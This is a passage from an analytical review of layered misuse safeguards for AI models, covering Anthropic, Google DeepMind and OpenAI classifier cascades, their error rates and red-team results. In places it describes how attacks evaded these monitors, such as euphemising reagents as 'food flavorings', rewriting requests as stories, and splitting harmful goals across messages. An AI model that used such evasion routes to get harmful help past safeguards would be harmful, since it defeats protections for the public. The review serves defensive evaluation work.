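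Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because queries are not independent. One person may send hundreds of variations of a single idea. The denominator also depends on the classifier, because the researchers counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This threshold excludes people who weren't really attacking the system, but a stricter classifier would put more people over it.

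The test also changed between systems. For the plain cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their grading criteria, and increased the rewards for attacks that worked on many questions. The practice and larger rewards presumably helped participants find more vulnerabilities, which may have made the newer systems look worse than they are. The new questions could have been harder or easier than the ones they replaced. Cunningham and colleagues argue that changing the guarded model mattered little when they compared the exchange classifier with the first generation, because earlier work found that robustness comes mainly from the classifiers. That seems plausible, but the newer models may also refuse more attacks by themselves.

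Finding no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all of the questions, is also limited evidence of robustness. No participant in the reward programme found an attack on the plain cascade that answered all eight questions in enough detail. Experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic reported more than 1,700 hours of testing on the production system without a universal jailbreak, but the results for the plain cascade suggest that other testers might find one.

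### Later layers and failures

Anthropic has since added other classifiers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new one for Claude Fable 5 blocks a particular jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". This figure alone isn't enough to tell whether detection improved, because lowering the threshold could have the same effect.

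Another layer uses the monitored model itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes a brief assessment that includes the type of harm and a priority for human review. This takes little extra computation, because the system has already stored the model's computations for the conversation and Claude generates only a few more tokens. The 2025 study's probe with an added question reused the monitored model in a similar way.

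On Claude Fable 5, the self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier rather than recall in the usual sense, because a harmful conversation that both miss does not count against the self-assessment. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for automatic refusals, but it may be acceptable for deciding what people should review first.

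Claude assesses every conversation, including those a probe would not have escalated, so this layer can find harm that a gated cascade misses. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The assessment improves detection, but it happens after the response and so can't prevent that response. Its errors may be correlated with those of the model's own safeguards, since whatever misled Claude when it answered could also mislead it when it assesses the answer.

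Adding classifier layers does not help if a configuration error turns them off. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant only for internal use that disabled blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations the classifiers flagged.

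## Google DeepMind's probe and language-model cascade for cyber misuse

Google DeepMind has also combined a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are a good test of detection from weak evidence because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how AI capabilities that help defenders find and patch vulnerabilities could also help attackers exploit them. Kramár and colleagues add that attack requests somewhat resemble ordinary programming questions, which are even more common.

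Google's policy depends partly on how much an answer would help an attacker. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model may analyse publicly known exploits and discuss defensive coding. It may also answer general questions about offensive techniques if they don't target a specific entity and the information is easy to find online. A response breaks the policy if it gives concrete help with an attack. But the classifiers that Kramár and colleagues tested read only the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, so they have to judge the request without the model's answer.

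### The two classifiers

The probe that the researchers selected for their cascade reads activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. A small neural network processes the activations for each token. From the result, the probe computes a value vⱼ, which is higher for tokens that suggest an attack, and a weight αⱼ, which determines how much the token counts. For every stretch of ten tokens, it takes a weighted average:

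average for the stretch = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

The probe takes the highest average anywhere in the prompt as the score. It does this with ten separately learned sets of weights and values and adds the results. The researchers trained it on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. They ran the training from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

The second classifier is a Gemini model with a fixed prompt that tells it how to detect cyber misuse. It answers yes or no and gives no score, so it has no threshold to adjust. The researchers tried eight other prompts. Most of them reduced either false alarms or misses but increased the other, and none beat the original on both.

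The probe classifies prompts with very high or very low scores, and Gemini classifies those whose scores fall in the deferral band between them. The band doesn't have to be centered on the threshold the probe would use alone.

### How the error weights move a threshold

To compare classifiers across nine test sets, Kramár and colleagues combine the results into one weighted error. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, misses have a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives have a weight of 2. The published totals match this formula, where each rate is an average over the test sets of that kind:

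weighted error = (50 × FPR on ordinary traffic + 5 × miss rate + 2 × FPR on hard negatives) / 57

With these weights, lowering a threshold is worthwhile only if it cuts the miss rate by more than ten percentage points for each point it adds to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

The researchers had first given misses a weight of 1, and the selected probe flagged 0.21% of short ordinary prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks. With a weight of 5, its threshold was lower, and the rates were 0.7% and 8.6%. The lower threshold removed about 8 points of misses and added about 0.5 points of false alarms. False alarms have a weight of 50, so the increase adds 50 × 0.5 = 25 to the weighted error. The reduction in misses subtracts only about 8 at a weight of 1, which makes the higher threshold better, but about 40 at a weight of 5, which makes the lower threshold better.

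The weight for hard negatives affects the reported error but probably not the thresholds, because the validation data contain only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, according to the paper's overview of its datasets.

A missed attack counts for more than a false alarm, even though the FPR has the larger weight, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a single miss changes the miss rate 10,000 times as much as a single false alarm changes the FPR. After weighting, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

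### Repairing the probe first

The table compares four classifiers used alone. The mean linear probe is the simple probe described earlier, which averages its score over the whole prompt.

| Test set | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False positive rate* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
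| Short hard negatives | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20% | 11.48% | 19.67% | 13.11% |
| *Share of attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% |
| Long-context attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% |
| Adaptive prompts | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% |
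| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% |

Improving the probe reduced the weighted error from 6.18% to 2.64% before the researchers added a second layer. By the formula above, about half of that reduction came from long-context attacks and about a third from known jailbreaks. The selected probe also beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which had a weighted error of 3.71%. The probe uses less than a ten-thousandth as much computation as running a language model.

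Different parts of the new design seem to have fixed these two problems. Another probe used the same kind of weighted average but took it over the whole prompt instead of ten tokens at a time. It missed 2.40% of the jailbreaks, about the same as the selected probe, but it still missed 87.88% of the long-context attacks.

A weighted average fails on long prompts because the ordinary tokens can outweigh the suspicious ones when there are enough of them. If ten tokens in a harmful request each have 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they have about 91% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt. They have only about 1% in a 900,000-token prompt, which is roughly the average length of the long harmless prompts in this study. Averaging over ten tokens at a time avoids this dilution.

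Training on long prompts also reduced the whole-prompt probe's miss rate on long-context attacks to 1.34% and its weighted error to 2.38%, but it required 22 times the resources.

Keeping the highest score in a prompt can cause false positives, because a long harmless prompt gives the probe many chances to make a mistake. The selected probe flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, while the whole-prompt version flagged none. The moving-average probe, which had done well in Anthropic's 2025 study, did much worse here. It missed only 1.73% of long-context attacks but flagged 13.55% of long harmless prompts and 75.41% of multi-turn hard negatives. Its weighted error was 8.63%, higher than the mean linear probe's.

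Training settings may have put both linear probes at a disadvantage. In a separate test on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a linear classifier from earlier research. They attribute the gap to using settings tuned for larger probes. A well-trained linear probe might therefore have reduced the new design's advantage, although it would still have had the averaging problem.

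### What the cascade added

Kramár and colleagues report that their cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had its lowest error when it deferred about 8% of prompts. That error was lower than that of Flash alone (2.04%) or the probe alone (2.64%).

The benefit depended on deferring the right prompts. If the cascade had sent a random 8% to Flash, its expected error would have been 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or about 2.59%. Its actual error was below 2.04%, so it removed at least 0.6 points, nearly a quarter of the probe's weighted error, by deferring only 8% of prompts. The probe's mistakes must have been fairly concentrated among its middling scores, unlike those of the overconfident screens discussed earlier.

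Deferring more than about 8% increased the error again. As an invented example, suppose the probe is wrong on 20% of prompts with middling scores and Flash is wrong on 8% of them. Deferring 100 of these prompts removes 12 errors. On prompts with very high or low scores, the probe might be wrong only 0.5% of the time and Flash 1.5%, so deferring 100 of those adds one error. The published results suggest that Flash could replace correct probe answers with wrong ones on known jailbreaks, where it missed more than three times as many as the probe, and on short hard negatives, where it flagged twice as many.

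To find the best thresholds, the researchers start by deferring every prompt to Flash, then return prompts to the probe, beginning with the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they return prompts from whichever end of the range raises the error least, or lowers it most, per Flash call avoided. Returning the first few prompts can reduce both the cost and the error.

Both stages use Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the probe reading the model's activations and the other stage prompting it. Anthropic's results suggested that using two different networks might matter more than whether one of the detectors is a probe. The Gemini results show that two detectors built on the same network can still have quite different strengths, perhaps because the probe learned from labelled examples while the prompted model only followed instructions. Kramár and colleagues do not report how often the two detectors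 made the same mistakes.

The paper also reports that a cascade beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth (2%) of the cost. This does not quite fit a deferral rate of 8%. If every prompt cost the same to classify, deferring 8% of them would cost about 8% as much as running Flash on everything. The two figures may describe different points on the same curve, or the deferred prompts may have been shorter than average. A passage in the appendix, probably left over from an earlier version, gives a deferral rate of about 3% for what appears to be the same cascade.

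The deferral rate might also differ in production. By the paper's counts, more than a third of the test prompts were attacks, and ordinary traffic would probably have fewer prompts that the probe would score as suspicious.

### How certain the improvement is

Kramár and colleagues warn that most of the confidence intervals overlap and caution readers about the apparent ranking of the methods. Some of the test sets are small. For example, the rates for multi-turn hard negatives are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably had 61 conversations. If the sizes of the other sets can be inferred from their rates in the same way, the researchers' formula for language models gives a 95% interval for Flash of roughly 1.7% to 2.4%.

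A few prompts can greatly change the weighted error. The selected probe flagged 10 of the 812 long harmless prompts, and Flash flagged 6. Because of the weight of 50, the probe's four extra false alarms account for more than a third of the gap between its weighted error of 2.64% and Flash's 2.04%.

The probes' intervals measure how much the error would change if the researchers trained another 100 copies and chose the best. They don't include the uncertainty from having a limited number of test prompts. The cascade's intervals don't include it either, because they come mostly from the probe's interval.

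The researchers also chose the cascade's best point by plotting results for different thresholds on the test data. They don't consider this a problem because they varied only one parameter, but the best point may still have been partly luck.

There is therefore fairly weak evidence that the cascade caught more attacks or raised fewer false alarms than Flash, but much stronger evidence that it saved money. At one twelfth of the cost, the cascade would be useful even if its error were slightly higher than Flash's.

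### What stayed hard

Hard negatives, multi-turn attacks and adaptive prompts caused problems for both kinds of detector. Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of short hard negatives, while the selected probe flagged 0.7% and 6.71% respectively. The probe missed about one in four multi-turn attacks, and Flash missed about one in seven.

It is hard to compare these rates directly because each classifier strikes a different balance between false alarms and misses. The bell-curve model can roughly correct for this by estimating the separation from both rates:

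d = Φ⁻¹(recall) + Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the area under the bell curve into a distance from the mean in standard deviations. The table applies this formula to the published rates and compares attacks with hard negatives of the same length.

| Classifier | Separation, short prompts | Separation, multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Selected probe | 2.9 | 1.8 |
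| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 1.9 |

On short prompts, Flash and Pro separate attacks from harmless requests almost equally well, so they seem to differ mainly in how readily they flag a request. The selected probe missed the same share of attacks as Flash but raised half as many false alarms on hard negatives, and it flagged the same share of hard negatives as Pro but missed about half as many attacks. At least some of the language models' errors therefore came from weak detection. The earlier suggestion that the prompts contain too little evidence could explain why Flash and Pro perform alike, but it can't explain all of their errors.

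The probe's advantage may come from its training rather than from finding more evidence of harm. It was trained on expert-labelled examples, so it could learn where the experts drew the line between attacks and legitimate security work, while Gemini had only a general prompt. If that explains the difference, a more precise prompt might help Gemini, although the eight alternative prompts did not. The difference between the probe and Flash is also only 11 false alarms, if the set contained 149 prompts, as the percentages seem to imply.

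In multi-turn conversations, the probe, Flash and Pro separated attacks from harmless conversations about equally well. Flash missed about half as many attacks as the probe but flagged more harmless conversations. The conversations should have contained enough evidence, because the attacks in this set become explicitly malicious by the end. The probe's training data had only 41 multi-turn attacks, which may explain some of its errors.

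For the adaptive prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead disguised each short attack by rewriting it as part of a story. This could have removed the harmful request, so the researchers used another model to check the responses. A rewritten attack counted as successful only if the response was at least as harmful as the answer a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request. If Gemini could recover the harmful request from the story, the prompt probably contained enough evidence for a better detector to detect the attack. A classifier that also read the response, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, might catch these attacks more easily.

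Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Some of the probes they tested missed far fewer adaptive prompts, but only by flagging much more harmless content. One missed 3.94% of adaptive prompts but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts.

Some of the poor results may come from the suspected labelling errors, though the researchers still think all their classifiers are far from perfect. The selected probe and Flash both missed 8.58% of short attacks, and several other probes missed between 8% and 10%. Even the probe that flagged nearly half of the ordinary long prompts missed 8.35% of short attacks. If these classifiers all missed the same attacks, some of those prompts may have wrong labels or too little evidence of harm. Checking this would require a list of the prompts each classifier missed, because the published rates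 don't identify them.

### Use in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They don't say whether Google also deployed the cascade, but the research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind use cascades that start with a probe.

Google DeepMind lists query filters and input filtering among the possible safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro, but does not give their error rates or explain how they work. The results for Google's cascade come only from test sets and the Gemini 2.5 generation of models, whereas Anthropic has published refusal and escalation rates from a month of real traffic. A newer Gemini model might be a better second stage, but it would produce different activations, so the developers would need to retrain the probe and choose new thresholds.

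## OpenAI's topic filter followed by a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's first stage checks whether content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology. This is easier than detecting harm, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their first stages to do. OpenAI described the design in its July 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and use other software. A fast classifier checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Anything about biology goes to a reasoning model, a language model that works through a question step by step before answering. This model compares the response with a written list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it.

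The most serious category on the list is weaponization, which covers help that is unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Next is high-risk dual use, which covers practical help with modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, help that a vaccine developer might also need. General scientific explanations count as low-risk, and the monitor should allow them.

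### Topic as a signal of harm

Suppose 2% of a service's exchanges concern biology and one in 1,000 of those is harmful. A million exchanges then include 20,000 about biology, of which 20 are harmful. If no user disguised the subject, a screen that recognised the topic perfectly would escalate all 20,000, including the 20 harmful ones, so its precision in detecting harm would be 0.1%.

Raising the screen's threshold would not help. A student's question about how viruses mutate can be as much about biology as a request for help with a weapon. If harmful exchanges score no higher for topic than harmless ones, a threshold strict enough to flag only 17 of the 19,980 harmless biology exchanges would also flag only about one in 1,200 of the harmful ones, so the screen would almost certainly miss all 20.

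Yet the same screen clears 98% of traffic without missing any harmful exchanges, so its AUC over all traffic is about 0.99. Among biology exchanges, its AUC is only 0.5. Topic is therefore very good evidence that most exchanges are harmless, but it doesn't help distinguish harmful biology exchanges from harmless ones.

The second stage has to separate harmful biology from harmless biology by itself. The odds that an escalated exchange is harmful are 1 to 999, so the second stage needs a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 for half of the final flags to be correct. If it catches 84% of the harmful exchanges, it can flag only 0.084% of the harmless ones, which gives about 17 correct flags and 17 false alarms. On the bell-curve model, that requires a separation of 4.1. The best separation for short prompts in Google's tests was 2.9, but that was for attacks against hard negatives, and most biology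 questions should be easier to recognize as harmless.

The topic screen doesn't make the reasoning model any better at this. If the reasoning model read all traffic, it would presumably recognise a tax question as harmless without help. The screen might prevent an occasional false alarm on another subject, but its main benefit is reducing what the reasoning model reads to about 2% of traffic.

### What the published figures measure

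OpenAI tested the two stages of the ChatGPT agent monitor separately, on different material and against different targets.

| Stage | Test set | What it should detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Prompts and responses representative of real traffic, with synthetic labels | Anything about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult prompts and responses, labelled by biology experts | Weaponization and dual-use content that gives real help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

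The 96.0% recall is the share of biology exchanges that the classifier catches, not the share of harmful ones. OpenAI chose the threshold to keep this recall at 95% or more. Recall divided by precision is about 1.3, so the classifier escalates about 1.3 exchanges for every biology exchange in the traffic. In the example, it would escalate about 26,000 exchanges, including about 6,900 on other topics. These false alarms use some compute, but the reasoning monitor should clear nearly all of them.

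The 83.8%, which commentators round to 84%, is the second stage's recall on a deliberately hard test set. The set includes jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor missed, as well as cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Recall on easier requests may well be higher.

The 64.7% precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how much of the test set was harmful. The monitor flagged 46% of the harmless items if half the test set was harmful, and about 5% if a tenth was. Both rates are far above the 0.084% required in the example, but they don't apply to real traffic, where most biology questions are far from borderline.

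If both recalls applied to the same harmful items, the system's recall would be between 79.8% and 83.8% by the bounds given earlier for a gate, and 80.4% if the misses were independent. This range is misleadingly narrow because the topic classifier's recall of harmful items could be quite different from its recall of biology in general. Explicit weapons requests may be unusually easy to recognise as biology, while disguised ones may be much harder. If the classifier passed only 70% of harmful items to the monitor, the system's recall would be between 53.8% and 70%.

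A test that ran the same harmful items through both stages would settle this. The ChatGPT agent card reports no such test, and it doesn't give the overlap between the two stages' misses or the false positive rate on real traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that it favoured recall over precision and that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published a month later, repeats the figures because GPT-5 used the same monitors and OpenAI did not test them again.

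A flag counts as correct if the content of the response violates the policy, whoever asked for it. This makes the monitor's task easier, because experts can often label a response without knowing what the user intends. But even a monitor whose flags were all correct could be blocking mostly legitimate researchers, so OpenAI planned a programme that gives vetted users fuller answers, as it later did for cybersecurity. Because the policy is so broad, more than one in 1,000 biology exchanges probably violate it. If one in 50 did, the second stage would need a likelihood ratio of only 49 for half of its flags to be correct.

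### Attacks that got past the model

OpenAI also trains the model itself to refuse. It tested ChatGPT agent without the monitors on prompts written by biology experts who had tried to get dangerous answers from it, and the model responded safely to 87.9% of them. On a filtered set of borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic, the figure was 96.9%. The monitors need to catch the remaining unsafe responses, but a jailbreak that gets past the model's refusals might also get past a monitor.

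In tests of GPT-5, participants on a platform run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups and reviewed ten examples from each. The monitor that checks responses would have blocked 58 of the 60, and OpenAI judged that the other two had been misgraded and were not really harmful.

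The monitor caught all 58 harmful examples that had gotten past the model, compared with 83.8% on the difficult test set. If the examples were independent, a 95% confidence interval for its recall would start at about 94%. But they came from only six groups of similar attacks, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

Attackers who know more about the monitor do better. The UK AI Security Institute had access to the monitors' design, their content policy and the reasoning they produced. It found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's own refusals but not the monitor, and one that got past every layer. OpenAI was patching that one when it published the system card. OpenAI also tracks flags by account, and argues that in practice anyone developing such an attack would have been flagged many times and eventually banned.

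### What a topic screen misses

A topic screen misses harmful text that doesn't appear to be about its topic. The attackers who got a model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" in its answers might get past a chemistry screen, because the text would read like cooking. The reasoning model would then never receive the exchange, even if it could have worked out what the words meant.

A harm screen, such as Anthropic's probe, is more likely than a topic screen to miss harmful requests that look harmless. Someone might ask, in the tone of a graduate student, why a virus culture keeps dying. A harm screen could score that question low, while a topic screen would escalate it because it is plainly about biology. An attacker has to hide the subject, not just the purpose, to get past a topic screen.

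Hiding the subject is probably harder, because the request must stay clear enough for the main model to give a useful answer, and the screen checks that answer too. FAR.AI, a research organisation that attacked GPT-5 for 80 hours, found one potential way past the whole monitoring system, but the quality of the answers fell substantially, according to OpenAI. This would fit the idea that disguising the subject makes the answers worse, although OpenAI doesn't describe how the attack worked.

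The topic screen's other drawback is that it escalates a lot of traffic when the topic is common, because it has to escalate nearly everything on the topic. A developer can make a harm screen escalate less by raising its threshold, though it will then miss some harmful exchanges, starting with the least suspicious. The table assumes that a topic screen passes 96% of harmful exchanges to the monitor and escalates 1.3 times the topic's share of traffic. The last column shows how well a harm screen would need to separate harmful from harmless traffic to match that recall and escalation rate.

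| Share of traffic on topic | Share escalated | Separation a harm screen would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 13% | 2.9 |
| 30% | 39% | 2.0 |

The probe in Google's cascade had a separation of about 3.8 between short cyberattack requests and ordinary short prompts, by the formula used for Google's classifiers. A harm screen of that quality would do about as well as a topic screen for a subject that makes up 2% of traffic. For a subject that makes up 30%, the harm screen could reach the same 96% recall while escalating only about 2% of traffic. This comparison favors the harm screen, because the probe did much worse on multi-turn and adaptive attacks.

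### From biology to cybersecurity

Cybersecurity probably takes more compute to screen for, at least in a programming tool, because ordinary code, such as code for a login page, can also involve security. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding agent, the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. It describes a two-stage monitor in which a high-recall detector flags cyber content and a reasoning model then classifies it. The policy again separates low-risk from high-risk dual use, and adds a category for harmful actions such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

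A flagged request could still get an answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, says that the system sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills, and that OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. A false alarm therefore did less harm to a programmer with a legitimate request than a refusal would have, which made a lower threshold easier to justify.

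A month later, OpenAI stopped switching models in this way. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a topic classifier for cybersecurity followed by a reasoning model that decides whether the user can see the response. For some customers, the system now blocked individual messages it judged high-risk. This made false alarms more disruptive, but OpenAI describes the monitor without giving its recall or precision, so we can't tell how often legitimate security work was affected.

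### A wider first stage for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a first stage with multiple topic classifiers. Some are updated versions of the earlier classifiers, and others use the model's internal activations, as a probe does. If any classifier flags the content, it goes to the reasoning model.

Sending an exchange to the monitor if any detector flags it suits a first stage, where extra false alarms only add compute. If two topic classifiers each flagged 96% of harmful exchanges, together they would flag between 96% and 100%, or 99.8% if their misses were independent. Activations might also help when users disguise the subject. To give a useful answer about "food flavorings", the model has to infer which chemicals the user means, and its activations may reflect this even though the text does not.

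For higher-risk uses, Astra also has a harm screen, in which activation classifiers check for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. If they find any, the system pauses the response while a separate check determines whether to block it. The system also escalates concerning conversations to the reasoning model. Where this screen runs, harmful content that hides its subject from the topic classifiers can still reach the reasoning model, unless the harm screen misses it too.

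OpenAI also evaluated the two stages of Astra's misuse monitor together, whereas the figures for ChatGPT agent did not cover the combined stages. The test set combined borderline cases from real traffic, conversations chosen by OpenAI's investigators and synthetic examples. Results on such a set can show how much harmful content the whole system catches, but they are little help in estimating how often it interrupts ordinary users.

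SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a mix of harmless biology requests and ones they should refuse. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1%. On the bell-curve model, these rates give a separation of about 2.6 for Astra and 2.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that Astra caught more mainly because it was stricter, since it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The test counts the model's own refusals as well as blocks by the monitors, so it can't isolate the effect of the new layers.

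## Harm that shows only across a longer text or several messages

A request to draft a notice from a company's IT department is ordinary, but it suggests phishing if the same user later asks for the replies to be sorted into a list of passwords. Running more classifiers on the first message would not help. The evidence is in the second, so a monitor has to read both. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this on a small scale when it reads a response together with its prompt.

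### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose the scores of individual messages have a separation of only 0.5 between harmful and harmless conversations. At a 1% FPR, a monitor that reads one message catches about 3% of the harmful conversations. If a conversation has n such messages with independent errors, the monitor can add up their scores. The distance between the average totals of harmful and harmless conversations is then n times as large, but the standard deviation of the totals is only √n times as large, so:

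D = nd/√n = d√n

Sixteen messages therefore have a combined separation of 2, which raises recall at a 1% false positive rate to about 37%. The same formula applies to a stack of independent detectors, but separate messages are more likely to add new evidence than several classifiers reading the same message.

The classifier's errors can still be correlated across messages. For example, a security engineer may use alarming vocabulary in every message, which would raise all sixteen scores even though the messages are harmless. The earlier formula for a stack of correlated detectors also applies here, with ρ as the correlation between messages.

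Harmless messages mixed into the conversation also reduce the gain, because they add noise to the total without adding evidence. If only m of the n messages carry evidence and their errors are independent, the separation is md/√n.

| Messages added up | Combined separation | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 3% |
| Sixteen, independent | 2 | 37% |
| Sixteen, correlation 0.1 | 1.26 | 14% |
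| Sixteen, correlation 0.3 | 0.85 | 7% |
| Sixteen independent, plus 16 harmless | 1.41 | 18% |
| Sixteen independent, plus 48 harmless | 1 | 9% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes more than half of the recall, which could not exceed about 23% however long the conversation became. Harmless messages matter less if the monitor can identify which messages belong together and ignore the rest.

The gain also depends on adding the scores before applying a threshold. Suppose the monitor instead applies a threshold to the score of each of the sixteen independent messages and flags the conversation if any score crosses it. To keep the FPR for whole conversations at 1%, the monitor can flag only about 0.06% of harmless messages, and it catches just 5% of harmful conversations.

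### Judging a response before it is finished

A monitor that reads a response as the model writes it also has to judge from incomplete evidence. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues show that a classifier trained on complete responses can do this badly. Their seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a macro F1 of 92.8% on complete responses, but 78.6% when it judged each response repeatedly as the text grew.

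Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels for individual tokens and for whole responses. To produce the token labels, the researchers had a language model identify harmful sentences, then marked the nouns, verbs and other content words in those sentences as harmful. One part of the monitor learns to score tokens, and another learns to score the whole response. A further penalty links the two:

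penalty = −log(1 − h + h × t)

Here h is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and t is the highest score of any token in it. If h is 0.9 and t is 0.2, the penalty is about 1.27. If t rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.09. The monitor therefore learns to find at least one harmful token in any response it rates as harmful. In use, it needs only the token scores, and it stops the response once it has found a set number of harmful tokens.

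The three sizes of monitor tested had macro F1 scores between 95.6% and 97.9%. The two smaller monitors were almost as accurate as classifiers of the same size that read complete responses, and the largest was more accurate than its counterpart. On average, the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It had to read harmless responses to the end because a harmful token could appear at any point, so the F1 scores do not measure how accurate it would be if it read only 18% of every response.

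Requiring ten harmful tokens instead of one before stopping a response increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 but lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

These results provide little evidence about detecting harm that appears late in a response. About a third of the words in the dataset's harmful responses count as harmful, and they are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end, so the opening usually contains plenty of evidence of harm. Li and colleagues describe one response that first warned against poaching and then began to explain how to do it, and they report that the monitor responded to the word "However" where the shift occurred. But their main results don't separate out responses that become harmful only near the end.

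The prompt may also be a strong clue to whether the response is harmful. In the dataset, nearly 99% of harmful responses followed a harmful prompt, compared with about 37% of harmless ones. A monitor that reads the prompt could often flag a response once the first few words show that the model is complying. That would be useful to a developer, but it would not show that the monitor can accumulate weak evidence over a long text.

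### Reading the whole conversation

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested whether earlier messages help a monitor recognise a harmful goal that a user has split into ordinary-looking requests. The requests came from DecomposedHarm, a dataset that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 alongside lightweight sequential monitors, which reassess a conversation as each message arrives. The benchmark uses 582 harmful sequences, each with three to thirteen requests, and 583 harmless ones. Google's Gemma 4 played an AI agent that carried out the requests, and also simulated the results of the agent's tool calls.

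The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. Recall is measured at a false positive rate of at most 10%, and the harmful conversations include versions with unrelated requests mixed in.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% |
| Conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% |
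| Conversation so far | Intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% |

The first two monitors judge the same action and differ mainly in how much context they have, so most of the improvement between them probably comes from the context. All nine models that ran the three monitors had the highest AUC when they read the whole conversation and judged its overall intent, and the lowest when they read one message. A Qwen model with only two billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.941 with the whole conversation, slightly above the 0.935 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached with single messages, though Luna's recall was higher, at 90.0% compared with 88.3%.

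Pramod and colleagues also tested nine prompts from Yueh-Han Chen's team that ask a model for the probability that a conversation's user messages and tool results serve a harmful goal. With five of the prompts, Gemma 4 caught between 93% and 95% of the harmful conversations. With the other four, it gave the maximum score to so many harmless conversations that no threshold could keep the false positive rate within 10%.

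The single-message monitor's recall of 78% suggests that many of the pieces weren't nearly harmless on their own. The monitor read the agent's actions, and some, such as sending a deceptive email, look suspicious without any history. Context could help more when every action looks ordinary. A 10% FPR is also far too high for automatic refusals. Most of the main monitors tested with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold at a 2% FPR, so the benchmark can't measure how much context would help at the rates a large service needs.

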